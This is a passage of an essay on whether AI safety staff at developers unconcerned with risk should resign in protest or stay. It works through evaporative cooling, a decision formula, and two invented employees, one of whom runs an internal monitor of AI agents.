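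Signing was fairly safe for most signatories because their bosses signed too, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. The bosses' signatures made the letter hard to dismiss as the complaint of a discontented minority, but they also meant it could not contain much that the bosses objected to. The letter contains no promise to slow down, no accusation against an employer and no threat to leave.

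So far the request has had modest results. The White House chose a voluntary accord with the companies in September. The next day, Kokotajlo told the Senate that the leaders who had agreed pacing was needed had not meaningfully done it. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to tackle pacing directly, which suggests that at least the idea has reached Congress.

Hubinger's reply to Coxon shows that someone can stay and be far blunter than the letter. The reply contained everything a resignation statement might, including a number and an admission that the employer had no plan. But Hubinger works at a company whose chief executive largely agreed. At OpenAI, the dismissal of three safety staff in October, in a dispute partly about contact with outsiders, will have made some people more careful. Safety staff at an unconcerned developer have less reason than staff at either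 company to expect their employer to tolerate such bluntness.

Someone who has already decided to leave might still speak out first and resign later. If the company tolerates it, they learn that they can speak out and keep their access. If the company dismisses them, they lose only a job they were about to give up, and the dismissal will probably attract attention. But they lose control of the timing and may lose access the same day, so they should hand over unfinished safety work beforehand. This is bad advice for someone whose work is going well, because they have much more to lose.

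### What leaving costs

The most worried members of a group are the most likely to leave it, and when they do, the group becomes less worried on average even if nobody changes their mind. This is called evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. Suppose ten people work on a model, and two of them put takeover risk at 40% while the other eight put it at 5%. The average is 12%. If the two resign, it falls to 5%. The remaining eight then have no colleagues who are more worried than they are, and they will interview the replacements.

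Departures can also prompt the people who stay to speak out. Hirschman used to treat exit and voice mostly as alternatives, but in 1993 he wrote about East Germany, where so many people left in 1989 that those who wanted to stay took to the streets to demand change. Hubinger and Marks are a smaller example, since they spoke out because a colleague had left. This seems most likely where the remaining staff already agree with the person leaving and can say so without much risk to themselves. An unconcerned developer has few such people, so cooling is more likely there.

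The damage from leaving also depends on whether colleagues were listening. If two worried researchers have argued for a year and persuaded nobody, the company loses little when they stop arguing. But they may have been the only people there who would have recognised a dangerous result.

Once safety staff leave, they can no longer test the company's newest model or see what its AI agents did last night. Their knowledge of how the company trains its models may also be out of date within a year.

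An employee can object to many decisions but can resign from a company only once. A researcher who resigns over a rushed test in March cannot resign over a much worse one in October. This gives people a reason to wait, but they can wait too long, because there is nearly always a worse decision that might come later.

Attention to a resignation may fade before anyone acts on it. Coxon's timing was poor for legislation, since the House was about to leave for six weeks, but good for an election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres had influenced their vote. Interest in AI had therefore lasted at least eight weeks. But new incidents had helped sustain it, and data centres worry many people who have never heard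 of misalignment, so someone who resigns in a quieter year can't count on interest lasting as long.

### Whether the leavers could have stayed

Shlegeris advised staying where safety staff are few after a reader asked whether the argument for ten people on the inside meant that fewer should quit in protest. A commenter named Zac replied that none of the few who had left in protest saw staying as viable. If Zac is right, Shlegeris was advising people to do something they had already found they could not do. Another commenter argued that leavers knew more than outsiders about what safety work could achieve at their company, so their leaving is evidence that it could achieve little. But the same commenter wondered whether all of them were candid about their reasons, since leaving over safety sounds better than leaving over poor performance.

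The evidence from people who left deserves some weight, but most of it is about research. A company that withholds compute and blocks publication may be unworkable for someone who wants to publish alignment papers. The same company might let an engineer install a monitoring system and keep it running for years. Shlegeris and Zac can therefore both be right about different people.

The public departures also came mainly from OpenAI, which had many safety staff, so someone who left could expect colleagues to carry on the work. But at a company with three safety staff, one resignation removes a third of them.

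### A test for leaving now

People who wonder whether to leave usually compare leaving with staying for good. It is more useful to compare leaving today with leaving in a year, because a person who stays can still go later. Leaving now does more good if

**o + m₀ > w + m₁**

Here *w* is the value of what the person would achieve in another year in the job, beyond what a successor would have done. It includes their influence on colleagues and subtracts any harm from speeding up AI or making the company look safe, as in the net-effect formula for a whole team. The value of a year's work outside, beyond what the next candidate for that job would have done, is *o*. The value of a public resignation statement is *m₀* if the person makes it today and *m₁* if they make it in a year. The test assumes that the outside job will still be available in a year. If it won't be, the case for leaving now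 is stronger.

So having something important to say is not enough reason to leave now. If the statement would be worth just as much next year, *m₀* and *m₁* cancel, and the decision depends only on which job does more good. The statement is a reason to leave now when it is about to lose value, for instance because a legislature will vote next month or the person's information will soon be out of date. It is a reason to wait when the person is still learning things that would make it more convincing.

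| What to ask | Favours leaving | Favours staying | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became of the last year's safety work? | leaders blocked it or ignored the results | it is running, and people act on it | *w* |
| Who benefits from the work? | mostly the product | mostly safety, and the company would not do it otherwise | *w* |
| Does the company use the person in its publicity? | yes, and it forbids corrections | nobody outside has heard of them | *w* |
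| Who would take over? | several able colleagues | nobody | *w* |
| Is there something to tell? | a first-hand fact that outsiders can check and act on soon | a general worry that others have already voiced | *m₀*, *m₁* |
| How good is the outside job? | important and hard to fill | others are waiting for it | *o* |

Safety staff deciding whether to leave should usually give the most weight to whether their work is being blocked. That work is the main reason to be at an unconcerned developer, and the other reasons, such as influencing colleagues or being there in case the politics change, are easy to exaggerate. But a single refusal doesn't mean the work is blocked, because a team that loses the argument over a four-week test may still be able to run a monitor that nobody minds.

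Having few safety staff at a company is a reason for them to stay only if they can do useful work there. If a company has two safety researchers and gives them no access to its important systems, they can do little, even though they are hard to replace.

A weakness of the test is that a person can decide to stay for one more year ten times in a row, and each decision may look reasonable while their standards slip. They can guard against this by naming in advance an event that would lower *w* enough to change the answer, and a date by which they will check for it.

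### Two employees

Nora and Felix are invented. They work at the same unconcerned developer, which has 1,000 researchers and eight safety staff.

Nora runs a program that reviews what the company's AI agents did the day before, covering about 60% of their internal use. Twice this year, an engineering team changed something because of the program's findings. Nobody else understands the program well enough to repair it, and no journalist has heard of her. She could move to a research nonprofit, which has several other good applicants. She thinks the company is careless, but she has no specific fact to reveal.

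Felix is well known. The company put his name in the announcement of its last model and has told him not to comment on how it describes his team. Leaders turned down his last three requests for tests, and he has spent most of the year reducing the model's needless refusals, which the product team would have done anyway. He knows first-hand that the company skipped a test it had publicly promised to run. A legislature will hold a hearing on such promises next month. An outside evaluator has been trying for a year to fill a post and wants him for it.

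The scores use the same invented units of risk reduction for both.

| | Nora | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Another year in the job (*w*) | 8 | −1 |
| A year outside (*o*) | 3 | 4 |
| Statement now (*m₀*) | 0.5 | 6 |
| Statement in a year (*m₁*) | 1 | 2 |
| Total for leaving now | 3.5 | 10 |
| Total for staying another year | 9 | 1 |

Nora should stay, even if she finds the place unpleasant and thinks its leaders are behaving badly. This depends almost entirely on the program. If the company moved its most capable agents to a secret project that the program had no access to, another year of her work might be worth only 2. Staying would then be worth 3 and leaving 3.5, and she should probably take the nonprofit job. She doesn't need to make an announcement, because it would add very little.

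Felix should leave before the hearing. He should leave even if nobody listens, because his work outside is worth 5 units more than his work inside, without counting any statement he makes. The statement mainly affects how and when he leaves. A checkable account of one skipped test will be more useful to the legislators than his opinion about human extinction. Before he resigns, he should get legal advice about what he may disclose.

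The company might respond to Felix's notice by offering him authority over the next model's release. If the offer were real, a year in that position could be worth 9 units, which would bring the total for staying to 11, compared with 10 for leaving. After three refusals, Felix has reason to doubt the offer, and a year is a long time to spend finding out whether it is real. He could ask the company to put the offer in writing and run the skipped test before the hearing. If it hasn't done both by then, he should testify as a former employee.
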